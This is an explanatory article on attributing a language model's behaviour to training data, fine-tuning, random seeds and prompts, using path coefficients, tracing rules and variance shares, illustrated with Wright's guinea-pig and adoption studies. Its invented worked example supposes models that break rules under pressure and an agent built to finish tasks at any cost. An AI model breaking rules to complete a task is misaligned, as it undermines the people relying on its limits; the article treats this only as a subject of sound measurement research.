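# Attributing an AI system's behaviour to upstream causes with path analysis and variance decomposition

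## Which upstream causes can shape a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on upstream factors, meaning anything fixed before the model answers that can change the answer. These include the text it learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, random events during training, and the wording of the request. Researchers can use two statistical methods to attribute a behaviour to these factors. Path analysis traces influence along the arrows of a diagram of causes. Variance decomposition measures how behaviour differs across many models or prompts and attributes portions of that variation to the factors.

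Both tools need the behaviour expressed as a number, called the behaviour score. It can measure the behaviour directly, such as the rate of rule-breaking, or more indirectly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) scored models on cognitive biases that psychologists first described in people. One of these is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. A neutral prompt asks the model what allocation level it would choose for some purpose, and a matched prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive when the model's answers shift in the direction of the bias.

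### From training data to answer

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage after the first starts from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at the end of the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report on six openly released language models, describes one such sequence in full. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model with random starting weights learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Pretraining produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for specific practical uses, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

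Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on smaller and more targeted material. It can involve several stages, any of which can alter the model's behaviour. The K2 Team first continued pretraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. They then made five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores the model's attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Finally, they merged the copies into one model and trained it on demonstrations.

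Chance affects a model through the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In pretraining, the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models differing only in seed give to each next token. These probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller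 ones.

The choice of seed can also reverse a conclusion when the effect under study is small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short phase of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters. In every category of practical task, the effect had the same direction across seeds. On a grammar test, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on the language model BERT, in which the fine-tuning seed substantially changed the results through both the initial weights and the data order.

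The prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the prompt is by far the cheapest upstream factor to vary. A tester can run thousands of prompts through one model in an afternoon, while a new pretraining run may cost millions.

A causal graph shows how these causes are connected, using arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Pretraining data and the pretraining seed point to the base model. The base model, the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning seed point to the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model and the prompt point to the answer. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so the graph needs one more source of chance pointing to the answer. No arrow runs directly from the pretraining data to the answer, because a pretraining document can affect the answer only through the weights,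 and only to the extent that its influence on them survives fine-tuning.

Researchers draw this graph at different levels of detail. Itzhak and colleagues place a latent bias between pretraining and behaviour, which the base model carries and later training may expose. They also assume that training randomness affects the visible behaviour but not the latent bias, which seems reasonable for fine-tuning. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common cause of several capabilities that affect one another, and fine-tuning as an outside intervention on those capabilities.

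### Two questions that are easy to confuse

When a model breaks a rule, an investigator may want to know what caused that model to do it, or why some models break rules more often than others. These two questions can have quite different answers.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a single model's behaviour would have changed if the updates from one training stage had not occurred. The stage effect is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the measured behaviour of the actual model and Y(0) is that of the model that would exist had the stage been skipped. Only Y(1) can be measured on the existing model, so Y(0) has to come from retraining without the stage or from an estimate.

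A stage effect is a difference between two histories, and it does not assign each cause a share of the outcome. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explained why such shares need not exist. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more, because there would be no wall without both men. A model's answer is more like the second wall, since fine-tuning has nothing to work on without a base model.

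Lewontin observed that scientists usually get round this problem by asking how much of the *variation* in height around the average is associated with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. The question about variation can have a sensible answer even when the question about one person has none. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) describes the same division between a single case, where the causes are too entangled for anyone to favour one of them, and a population, where one cause may well account for more of the variation.

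Variance decomposition cannot detect a cause that does not vary. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, showed this for disease. If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause, studies that compare its members will miss that cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Even when exposure varies, a major cause can account for little of the variance. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer deaths among a group of British civil servants, yet 95% of those deaths occurred in smokers. These figures are compatible because most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor guide to which individuals will, even though it causes nearly all the cases.

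The same thing happens with language models. Jin and colleagues studied a public leaderboard of 4,576 models, 332 of which derive from one base model, Qwen2.5-14B. These 332 share the same pretraining data, so the data explain none of the differences in their behaviour, although none of the models could write a sentence without that data. Across the whole leaderboard, pretraining explains some of the differences. When a single model answers many prompts, training factors explain none of the differences between its answers, while the prompt explains a good deal. Variance decomposition measures how much each cause contributes to differences within a particular collection of models and prompts, so the shares may not hold for another collection.

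### Measuring variation, and the gap between observing and setting

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If three models break a rule in 10%, 20% and 30% of tests, the mean is 20% and the distances from it are −10, 0 and 10 points. The squared distances are 100, 0 and 100, so the variance is 200/3, or about 67. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 8 points, and is in the same units as the score. Itzhak and colleagues estimated the effect of chance in fine-tuning by fine-tuning the same base model on the same data with three seeds and taking the standard deviation of the three bias scores.

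Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relationship. It is the average, across models, of the product of the two quantities, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A regression coefficient is a slope, the average difference in the outcome that goes with one more unit of a factor among cases that are alike in the equation's other factors. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports how well 41 openly available models kept track of a character's mistaken belief. The regression predicted their scores from the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and whether the model had been fine-tuned on instructions. Among models alike in the other two factors, those with ten times the parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average.

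That figure describes models that happen to exist. It does not follow that a developer who made one of them ten times larger, and changed nothing else, would gain 8 points. Observing a factor means sorting existing models by its value. Setting it means intervening, giving the factor a chosen value while the rest of the process stays as it was. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of setting as follows. Let ψ stand for the training recipe, which covers every controllable part of training, and let a be a change to it. The effect on an outcome y is then

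τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where E denotes an average over the randomness that remains and ∅ means that the recipe stays unchanged. A controlled experiment that trains many models with and without the change measures τ directly. For the largest models nobody can afford that experiment, and researchers often fall back on comparing released models.

### Why upstream factors go together

Developers choose a model's size, data and fine-tuning together, as parts of a single plan. Observing one of these causes can therefore give a different answer from setting it, though the two would agree if each cause were chosen independently at random. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, had 5 trillion tokens of pretraining and finished by learning from several teacher models. The 7-billion-parameter model had about 22 trillion tokens and finished with demonstrations plus a short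 extra stage. Comparing these two models means comparing size, data and recipe at once. The K2 Team made cleaner comparisons possible by deliberately giving four of its models the same pretraining data and recipe, which was expensive.

Some of the dependence is itself causal. Developers test a model after one stage and design the next stage around what they find. The extra stage for the 7-billion-parameter model existed because small models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training, and the team built its training examples from the model's own looping outputs. Here the behaviour of an earlier version shaped the fine-tuning data of a later one. (The causal graph still has no loop, since the earlier and the later version are separate points in it.)

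Time is another common cause, since both architecture and training data change with it. Newer models tend to have newer architectures, and they reach a given benchmark score with less computation. König and colleagues point out that training data changed over the same years, and that evidence suggests developers increasingly fit the data to the benchmark tasks. Comparing old models with new ones therefore cannot separate the effects of architecture and training data.

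A lab's decision about which models to publish can create a correlation between causes that are otherwise unrelated. König and colleagues report that some labs try many variants in private and publish the best score. Suppose good data and good fine-tuning are unrelated across all the models a lab trains, and the lab releases only models that score above some threshold. A released model with poor data must then have had good fine-tuning to pass, so the two are negatively correlated among released models.

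Statisticians can adjust for a common cause if they have measured it, but for language models they often lack the measurements. Developers of proprietary models commonly keep even the number of parameters secret, and many who publish a model's weights say little about its pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, contrasts the usual practice of releasing a final checkpoint with releasing the whole "model flow", meaning the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of every stage. Few developers release this much, so the analysis usually has to include the correlations that common causes produce.

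### An invented example

A small example with made-up numbers shows what a method has to deal with. Picture a large collection of cases, each of which pairs one model with one prompt, and five quantities:

- D is the amount of a certain kind of text in pretraining, say stories in which people break rules and profit from it.
- S is the amount of a certain kind of fine-tuning, say training that rewards a finished task and ignores how the model finished it.
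- P is the pressure in the prompt, such as a tight deadline.
- Y is the behaviour score, here a measure of rule-breaking.
- e collects everything else, including random seeds.

The equation that produces the behaviour score is

Y = 0.5D + 0.4S + 0.3P + e.

All variables except e are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model with D = 1 has one standard deviation more of the rule-breaking stories than the average model. D and S have a correlation of 0.6. P is independent of both, as it would be if a tester assigned prompts without regard to the model. The remainder e is independent of all three factors and has a variance of 0.26.

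The equation is causal, so its coefficients describe what happens when someone *sets* a factor. If a developer raised D by one standard deviation and held S and P fixed, Y would rise by half a standard deviation on average. In path analysis, 0.5 is the path coefficient of the arrow from D to Y. That arrow replaces the longer route through the base model and the fine-tuned model, which this simpler graph omits.

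An outsider who only observes the models has a harder task, because those with a high D mostly have a high S too, and their extra rule-breaking comes from both. The outsider also can't tell from the figure of 0.6 why D and S go together. The same developers may favour both for reasons of their own, or they may have seen what D did to the base model and chosen S in response.

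## How path coefficients divide a correlation among causal routes

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, faced the same difficulty with animals that an outsider faces with AI models. The causes he wanted to study varied together, and he could not set them one at a time. He first attempted a solution in 1918. According to Denis and Legerski's *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (2006), he used another scientist's correlations between rabbit bone measurements and concluded that growth of the whole body mattered more to the differences between individuals than growth of separate parts.

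The 1918 paper contained no causal graph and no path coefficients. Those came two years later, when Wright (1920), in *The Relative Importance of Heredity and Environment in Determining the Piebald Pattern*, asked why guinea pigs differ in their patches of white and coloured fur. An animal's coat depends on its genes, on conditions in the womb that it shares with its littermates, and on irregularities in its own development. Correlating the coats of relatives was easy, but it did not answer the question. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, quotes Wright's explanation from 1921 that a correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Littermates may look alike because they share genes or because they shared a womb, and the correlation between them mixes the two. To separate them, Wright drew the causes as a graph and gave each arrow a number. (In the 1920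 graph, according to *Cause and Correlation in Biology*, drawings of guinea-pig coats took the place of variable names.)

### Path coefficients and the tracing rules

The number on an arrow is its path coefficient:

path coefficient = regression coefficient × sd(cause) / sd(effect),

where sd stands for standard deviation. The regression coefficient comes from an equation that contains all the direct causes of the effect, and the two standard deviations convert it from original units into standardised ones.

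Suppose each extra billion tokens of rule-breaking stories raises a model's rate of rule-breaking by 2 percentage points. Across the collection, the amount of such text has a standard deviation of 2 billion tokens and the rate has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the path coefficient is 2 × 2/8 = 0.5. In the invented example, D, S, P and Y all have a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficients in the equation are already path coefficients. The remainder e has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so its path coefficient is also about 0.51. Unlike a correlation, a path coefficient can be larger than 1.

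To find the correlation between any two variables, start at one of them and follow the arrows to the other by every permitted route. Three rules decide which routes count:

- A route may run backwards along arrows, from effects to causes, and then forwards, from causes to effects. It may also run in one direction only. It may not run forwards and then back.
- A route may pass through each variable only once.
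- A route may include at most one two-headed arrow, which stands for a correlation that the graph leaves unexplained.

Multiply the coefficients along each route, then add up the products. The sum is the correlation.

Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, stated the first rule as "never forward and then back". In the invented example, D and P both have arrows to Y. Without this rule, the route from D forward to Y and back to P would contribute 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the correlation between D and P, even though they are independent. Sharing an effect does not make two causes correlate unless somebody selects the cases by that effect, as labs do when they publish only their best-scoring models.

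The sum itself follows from the definition of correlation as an average product of standardised variables. Multiplying the equation for Y by S and averaging over all cases gives

corr(S,Y) = 0.5 × corr(D,S) + 0.4 × corr(S,S) + 0.3 × corr(P,S) + average of (S × e).

The last two terms are zero because P and e are independent of S. A variable's correlation with itself is 1, so the result is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.70. Each term is the coefficient on one arrow into Y multiplied by the correlation between that arrow's cause and S. Wright's 1931 paper *Statistical Methods in Biology* gives this step in general form. If a correlation on the right-hand side itself comes from arrows, the analyst repeats the step, replacing the later variable with its direct causes. The graph has no loops, so the replacements eventually end, leaving a sum of products, one for each permitted route. Every replacement moves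 from an effect back to its causes, so a route that runs forwards and then back never appears.

Peña explains in *Towards Conditional Path Analysis* that the same procedure gives covariances when the variables are in their original units. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two variables' standard deviations. The analyst multiplies each route's product of path coefficients by the variance of the variable where the route's arrows start, if the route has such a variable.

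These rules are enough to solve the guinea-pig problem. Let h be the coefficient from an animal's genes to its coat, and w the coefficient from the shared womb to the coat. The only route from a parent's coat to its offspring's runs back to the parent's genes, forward through a germ cell to the offspring's genes, and on to the offspring's coat. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022) derives a value of ½ for the part of the route between the parent's genes and the offspring's genes when mating is random, so the correlation between the two coats is h × ½ × h = h²/2.

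Three routes connect two littermates. The routes through the mother and the father contribute h²/4 each, because each includes the link between parent and offspring twice. The route through the womb contributes w². The correlation between littermates is therefore h²/2 + w², and subtracting the correlation between parent and offspring leaves w². The squared coefficients of independent causes add up to 1, so irregular development accounts for the variation that heredity and the womb do not. Dong reports Wright's finding that in randomly mated animals, heredity determined 42.2% of the variation and irregular development 57.5%, which leaves about 0.3% for the womb. Irregular development plays much the same role here as the random seed does in training.

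### Direct and total effects

The invented example left open why D and S have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose first that D causes S, because developers test the base model, notice a habit that the stories produced, and choose fine-tuning that builds on it. The graph then has an arrow from D to S. The only other cause of S is an independent remainder, so the arrow's coefficient equals the correlation, 0.6.

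D now affects Y by two causal routes. Its direct effect is 0.5. Raising D by one standard deviation also raises S by 0.6, and each unit of S raises Y by 0.4, which adds 0.24. The total effect of D is

0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.74.

A lab that adds more of these stories should expect the direct effect if it keeps its fine-tuning unchanged, and the total effect if its fine-tuning team responds to the new base model as it usually does.

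S has only one causal route to Y, so its direct and total effects are both 0.40. Its correlation with Y is larger, because a second permitted route runs back from S to D and then forward to Y:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

S does not cause the extra 0.30, which arises because models with a high S also tend to have a high D. An analyst who compared models with different amounts of S and treated the whole 0.70 as the effect of fine-tuning would overstate that effect by 75%. D's correlation with Y is 0.74, the same as its total effect, because both of its routes to Y in this graph run forwards. For P, the direct effect, the total effect and the correlation are all 0.3.

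### Different graphs with the same correlations

Suppose instead that the arrow runs from S to D, again with a coefficient of 0.6, as it might if a lab settled on its fine-tuning first and then chose pretraining data to suit it. D keeps only its direct route to Y, so its total effect falls to 0.50. S gains a route through D, so its total effect rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The correlations do not change. D still has a correlation of 0.74 with Y, but 0.24 of that now comes from S, their common cause.

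The two factors may also be correlated without either causing the other. A plan to build an agent that finishes its tasks at any cost could shape both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. If the path coefficients from the plan are 0.75 to D and 0.8 to S, the plan produces a correlation of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 between D and S. Each factor's total effect is then equal to its direct effect.

| Why D and S go together | Total effect of D | Total effect of S | Correlation of D with Y | Correlation of S with Y |
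|---|---|---|---|---|
| D causes S | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| S causes D | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| A plan causes both | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Even perfect measurements of a million models would show the same correlations under all three graphs. If the variables follow a normal distribution, nothing else in the measurements of D, S, P and Y could distinguish the graphs either. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* has a botanical example of the same problem. A plant's seed output correlates with the weight of the seed it grew from, its height, its leaf area and its number of leaves. A botanist can treat the four traits as correlated causes of seed output, suppose that seed weight influences the other three, or suppose that seed weight influences only height, which then influences the leaves. Seed weight affects seed output by different routes in each graph. *Graphical Tools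 for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, by Chen and Pearl, surveys path-tracing methods, including ways to find such equivalent graphs.

Correlations can still rule out some graphs. Suppose D affects Y only through S. The arrow from S to Y would then need a coefficient of 0.70 to match the correlation between S and Y, and the correlation between D and Y would be 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42. The actual correlation between D and Y is 0.74, so this graph fails. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* describes a common version of this test, in which the analyst removes a weak arrow and checks whether the smaller graph still fits. It also warns that a good fit does not validate the causal hypothesis.

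Knowing which event came first can settle the direction of a causal arrow, but in social data the direction is often uncertain. *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* discusses George Udny Yule's early study of poverty, in which pauperism tended to rise where parishes gave more relief outside the poorhouse. The relief may have encouraged pauperism, but a parish with a sudden increase in paupers may also have chosen to give outside relief rather than build a poorhouse, in which case pauperism caused the relief.

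Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a model's fine-tuning cannot have caused its pretraining data. If S means the fine-tuning itself, this rules out an arrow from S to D. However, the developer's plan came before both stages and could have influenced both. In the example, let q be the coefficient of the arrow from D to S, and suppose a plan produces the rest of the correlation of 0.6. D's total effect is then 0.5 + 0.4q, which lies between 0.50 and 0.74 as long as the plan does not push D and S in opposite directions. A lab's design documents might narrow this range, but measuring more models would not.

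### Niles's criticism and Wright's reply

All these calculations start from a graph that somebody has drawn, and Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked Wright on this point in 1922. As a follower of the statistician Karl Pearson, who regarded causation as nothing more than perfect correlation, Niles objected to Wright's distinction between the two. His more lasting objection, which Denis and Legerski quote, was that Wright assumed he could draw in advance a fairly simple graph that truly represented how the variables act on one another. Niles argued that because every cause has causes of its own, a complete graph would have to cover the whole universe, and even then there would be no logical place to stop.

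Niles also produced examples in which the method seemed to give impossible coefficients. Dong traces these to Niles drawing his graphs without arrowheads and then deriving the wrong equations from them. Niles blamed the draughtsman, but Dong finds this unconvincing because the calculations show the same misunderstanding.

Wright (1923), in *The Theory of Path Coefficients a Reply to Niles's Criticism*, answered that he had never offered a general formula for deducing causes from correlations. His method combined correlations with causal knowledge the investigator already had. He added that in practice scientists can isolate part of the universe and study causation within it. Niles replied that the mathematics seemed sound if one granted the assumptions, but that he did not grant them.

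Wright was right about the logic, but he had not explained when it is safe to stop adding causes. Dong's modern answer is that a graph can leave out the earlier causes of its variables if the variables with no arrows into them are independent of one another. In the example, e may have any number of causes, provided that none of them also affects D, S or P. Niles had reason to ask how investigators would know this, because they can be wrong about it.

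Denis and Legerski conclude that researchers should detach path analysis from causation and treat it as an enhanced form of regression. This is sensible when nobody has justified the graph, but as a general rule it would give up too much, because without the arrows a developer could not tell whether to expect a change of 0.74 or 0.50 from changing D.

### Omitted common causes and measurement error

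In practice, Niles's worry is that the graph may omit a common cause. Freedman (1987), in *As Others See Us*, imagines a large sample in which each extra year of schooling goes with about 5% more income. Family background affects both schooling and income, so the 5% is a biased estimate of how much another year of schooling would raise income. The investigator can add family background to the graph, but then has to consider age, sex and ability too. Freedman points out that we can never tell from data on an equation's variables whether the equation is causal. It is causal only if the data arose as if by experiment, with the value of each cause set independently of the remainder.

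Assigning prompts at random meets this condition for P, but nobody assigns pretraining data at random across the models on a public leaderboard. A cautious lab might remove rule-breaking stories from its data and also add safety training that the analyst has not measured. Its models would then have a low D and rarely break rules, partly because of the safety training, and the analyst would overestimate the effect of D.

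The distortion can even change the sign of a coefficient. In 1931 Wright reanalysed intelligence tests that the psychologist Burks had given to some 200 adopted children, about 100 children living with their own parents, and the parents in both groups. Burks had also graded each home environment. Wright first ran an ordinary regression of the child's score on the parents' scores and the home grade. The standardised coefficient of the home was +0.35 among the adopted children and −0.13 among the others. Taken causally, these coefficients would mean that good homes helped adopted children and slightly harmed the others.

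Wright refused to interpret these coefficients causally, because the regression had no term for the child's heredity. Heredity is likely to correlate with both the parents' scores and the quality of the home in families raising their own children, but it should correlate with neither for adopted children, since Burks had found no selective placement by intelligence. When Wright added heredity to the graph, the same underlying effect of the home fitted both groups. He had to assume that heredity accounted for everything the home grade did not, at least among children raised by their own parents. He could not test this assumption with the data, and he acknowledged that unmeasured parts of the environment might also contribute.

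The graph for children living with their own parents had five unknown coefficients, but Wright had only four equations. He obtained the fifth from adopted children, whose heredity was no longer linked to their home. Researchers could do something similar for language models by training a few small models on randomly assigned data, estimating the data's effect, and using that estimate in an analysis of released models. They would have to assume that the effect is the same at both scales.

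Measurement error can mislead an analyst even when the graph contains every relevant cause. Suppose the analyst cannot observe D and uses an automatic classifier to estimate it. The classifier's score, M, has a correlation of 0.8 with D, and its errors are random. The graph gains an arrow from D to M, and the tracing rules give M a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with S and 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592 with Y. A regression of Y on M and S then produces these coefficients:

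- for M, (0.592 − 0.48 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.33
- for S, (0.70 − 0.48 × 0.592) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.54

P is independent of both, so including it would not change the coefficients. The true direct effects are 0.5 for D and 0.4 for S, so the error has reversed their order. S contains information about D that M lacks, so the regression attributes part of D's effect to S. An analyst who knows less about the pretraining data than about the fine-tuning will tend to blame the fine-tuning too much.

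If the analyst knows that M has a correlation of 0.8 with D, dividing M's correlations by 0.8 restores the correct values of 0.6 and 0.74. Burks had corrected her correlations for unreliable measurement before Wright used them. A more elaborate remedy treats repeated measurements as imperfect signs of a hidden true value. Freedman thinks this only moves the problem, because the link between the measurements and the hidden value needs its own assumptions. He also warns about nonlinear relationships, which a single path coefficient cannot describe.

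### When the spread of a factor changes

A path coefficient may be accurate for one collection of cases and wrong for another, even if every cause works in the same way in both. The reason is that its formula contains two standard deviations. In the invented example, suppose a tester writes a new set of prompts in which pressure varies twice as much, so that P has a standard deviation of 2. The models are the same, and one unit of pressure still raises Y by 0.3. But P now contributes 0.3² × 4 = 0.36 to the variance of Y, up from 0.09. The variance of Y rises from 1 to 1.27, and its standard deviation rises to about 1.13. The new path coefficients are

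- for D, 0.5 × 1/1.13 = 0.44
- for S, 0.4 × 1/1.13 = 0.35
- for P, 0.3 × 2/1.13 = 0.53

Pressure has gone from the weakest of the three factors to the strongest because the tester chose more varied prompts. Each unit of pretraining data (D) still has an effect of 0.5, but someone who read these coefficients as properties of the models would conclude that pretraining data now matters less.

The statistician John Tukey argued in 1954 for replacing path coefficients with regression coefficients in the original units, and Turner and Stevens took up the proposal in 1959. In his reply, *Path Coefficients and Path Regressions*, Wright objected to the idea that researchers had to choose between the two forms. He had already written in his 1931 paper on intelligence tests that the coefficient in original units, and not the path coefficient, could in theory be carried over from the adopted children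 to the others. His equations give the home a path coefficient of 0.29 for the adopted children and about 0.27 for the others, although he assumed that an equal improvement in the home had the same effect on both. The path coefficient is smaller for the others because good heredity and good homes tend to go together in that group, which increases the spread of the children's scores.

Coefficients in original units are useful to a developer who wants to know what will happen after adding another billion tokens of some kind of text. They are less useful for comparing the effect of that text with the effect of prompt pressure, because the two are measured in different units. Standardising the coefficients makes the comparison possible, but only for the range of data and prompts in the collection. Analysts who publish path coefficients should therefore also publish the standard deviations, so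 that others can convert the coefficients back into original units.

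## Why the variance shares of correlated causes do not add up

A path coefficient gives the size of an effect, but people who compare AI models often want to know what percentage of the variation in rule-breaking comes from pretraining data and what percentage comes from fine-tuning. Wright could answer such questions about guinea-pig coats by squaring his path coefficients, because the causes in his graph were independent and the squares added up to 1. When causes are correlated, the squares generally do not add up to 1. Statisticians have proposed several other ways to divide the variance, but for the same data, one method can assign a cause three times the share that another does.

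### The equation of complete determination

A full account of the variance comes from squaring the equation for Y. Measure every variable from its mean, square both sides and average over all cases. The left side becomes the variance of Y. On the right, each factor multiplied by itself gives its squared coefficient times its variance. Each pair of factors appears twice, so it gives twice the product of the two coefficients and the covariance. The products of e with the factors average to zero because e is independent of them, which leaves only the variance of e. Dividing everything by the variance of Y turns the coefficients into path coefficients:

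1 = Σ pᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢ rᵢⱼ pⱼ + pₑ²

Here pᵢ is the path coefficient of factor i, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between factors i and j, and pₑ is the path coefficient of the remainder. The second sum runs over all pairs of factors. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* derives this equation, which is called the equation of complete determination. Wright gave a version in 1920 for one independent cause and two correlated ones: a² + b² + c² + 2bc·r = 1. He described the extra term, 2bc·r, as joint determination. *The Reticular Action Model* (Boker, 2018) quotes the passage.

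The invented example has the same form, with a remainder added:

1 = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.26

The first three numbers are the squared path coefficients of D, S and P, and the last is the variance of e. The three factors together explain 0.74 of the variance, but their squared coefficients add up to only 0.50. The other 0.24 is the covariance term of D and S, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4. The effects of D and S tend to shift a model's score in the same direction, so the behaviour scores vary more than they would if D and S were uncorrelated.

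The covariance term belongs to neither factor alone, because it would vanish if D had no effect on Y, if S had no effect on Y, or if the two were uncorrelated. Suppose a common plan causes both, and a regulator makes every developer use the same amount of D while S varies as before. The variance of Y falls by 0.49, which is D's squared term plus the whole covariance term. If the regulator equalises S instead, the variance falls by 0.40, which is S's squared term plus the same covariance term. Equalising both lowers the variance by 0.65. The two separate reductions add up to more than that, 0.89, because each includes the covariance term.

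Wright's analysis of Burks's intelligence tests contains a covariance term of this kind. For the children living with their own parents, solving Wright's equations gives shares of the variance of about 0.07 for the home, 0.81 for heredity and 0.12 for the covariance term. No measurement could assign that 0.12 to heredity or to the home. For the adopted children, the covariance term is zero.

### First-in and last-in shares

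Many analysts run regressions with and without a factor and see how much the explained variance changes, instead of writing out the covariance term. That change depends on which other factors the regression already contains.

The first-in share is the variance that a factor explains when it is alone in the regression, which equals its squared correlation with Y. In the example the first-in shares are

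- for D, 0.74² = 0.5476
- for S, 0.70² = 0.49
- for P, 0.30² = 0.09

The variance shares add up to 1.13, which is well above the 0.74 that the factors explain together and even exceeds the total variance.

A factor's last-in share is the explained variance it adds when it enters the model after all the others. S and P explain 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 without D, so D adds 0.74 − 0.58 = 0.16. D and P explain 0.6376 without S, so S adds 0.1024. P adds 0.09. These shares add up to 0.35, less than half of the 0.74 that the three factors explain together.

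Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, gives formulas that show where the discrepancy comes from. With the example's numbers, the first-in share of D is

0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.0576 = 0.5476

The first-in share of D contains D's own square and the whole covariance term. It also contains 36% of S's square, because D alone can predict 36% of the variance of S. The first-in share of S also contains the whole covariance term, so adding the two shares counts that term twice. The last-in share of D is 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.16. It contains none of the covariance term and only 64% of D's own square, the part that comes from differences in D among models with the same S.

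P has a share of 0.09 by every method because it is independent of the other factors. Assigning prompts at random therefore avoids the problem for the prompt, but not for the training factors.

An analyst can make the shares add up by entering the factors one at a time and assigning each the variance it adds when it enters. If D enters before S, D gets 0.5476 and S gets 0.1024. If S enters first, S gets 0.49 and D gets 0.16. Both pairs add up to 0.65, the variance that D and S explain together, but D's share is more than three times as large when D enters first.

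*Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression* (Wolfle, 1982) gives an example from sociology. A father's education and occupation together explained 31% of the variance in how much schooling his son had. Education accounted for 27% when it entered the regression first and 8% when it entered second, while occupation accounted for 23% when first and 4% when second. Wolfle accepts both 27% and 8% as the share explained by father's education, since the figure depends on the order of entry.

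Analysts can easily miss the choice of order, because software may set the order automatically. In the statistical language R, according to Grömping (2015), *Variable importance in regression models*, the built-in command `anova` gives shares that depend on the order in which the user typed the factors. The command `Anova`, from an add-on package, gives last-in shares. Grömping considers order-dependent shares unacceptable except in the rare cases where the factors have a natural order. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley share, which Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, describe as the measure researchers generally find most plausible.

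### When causes offset each other

So far the first-in shares have added up to too much and the last-in shares to too little. A negative correlation can reverse both errors. Suppose developers who use many rule-breaking stories become worried when they test the base model, and then use less of the fine-tuning that rewards results however the model gets them. The correlation between D and S is now −0.6, and the equation's coefficients are unchanged.

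D and S together now contribute only 0.25 + 0.16 − 0.24 = 0.17, because the effect of one partly cancels the effect of the other. The total variance of Y falls from 1 to 0.52. The figures below are amounts of variance in the original units, so they are comparable with the earlier ones. (Dividing by 0.52 would turn them into fractions of the new total.)

The covariance of D with Y is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26, so its first-in share is 0.26² = 0.0676. The covariance of S with Y is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10, so its first-in share is 0.01. Each factor seems to have little effect on its own because models with a high value of one tend to have a low value of the other. The last-in shares are still 0.16 and 0.1024, because their formula contains only the square of the correlation.

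| D and S only | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance they explain together | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Sum of squared coefficients | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sum of first-in shares | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Sum of last-in shares | 0.26 | 0.26 |

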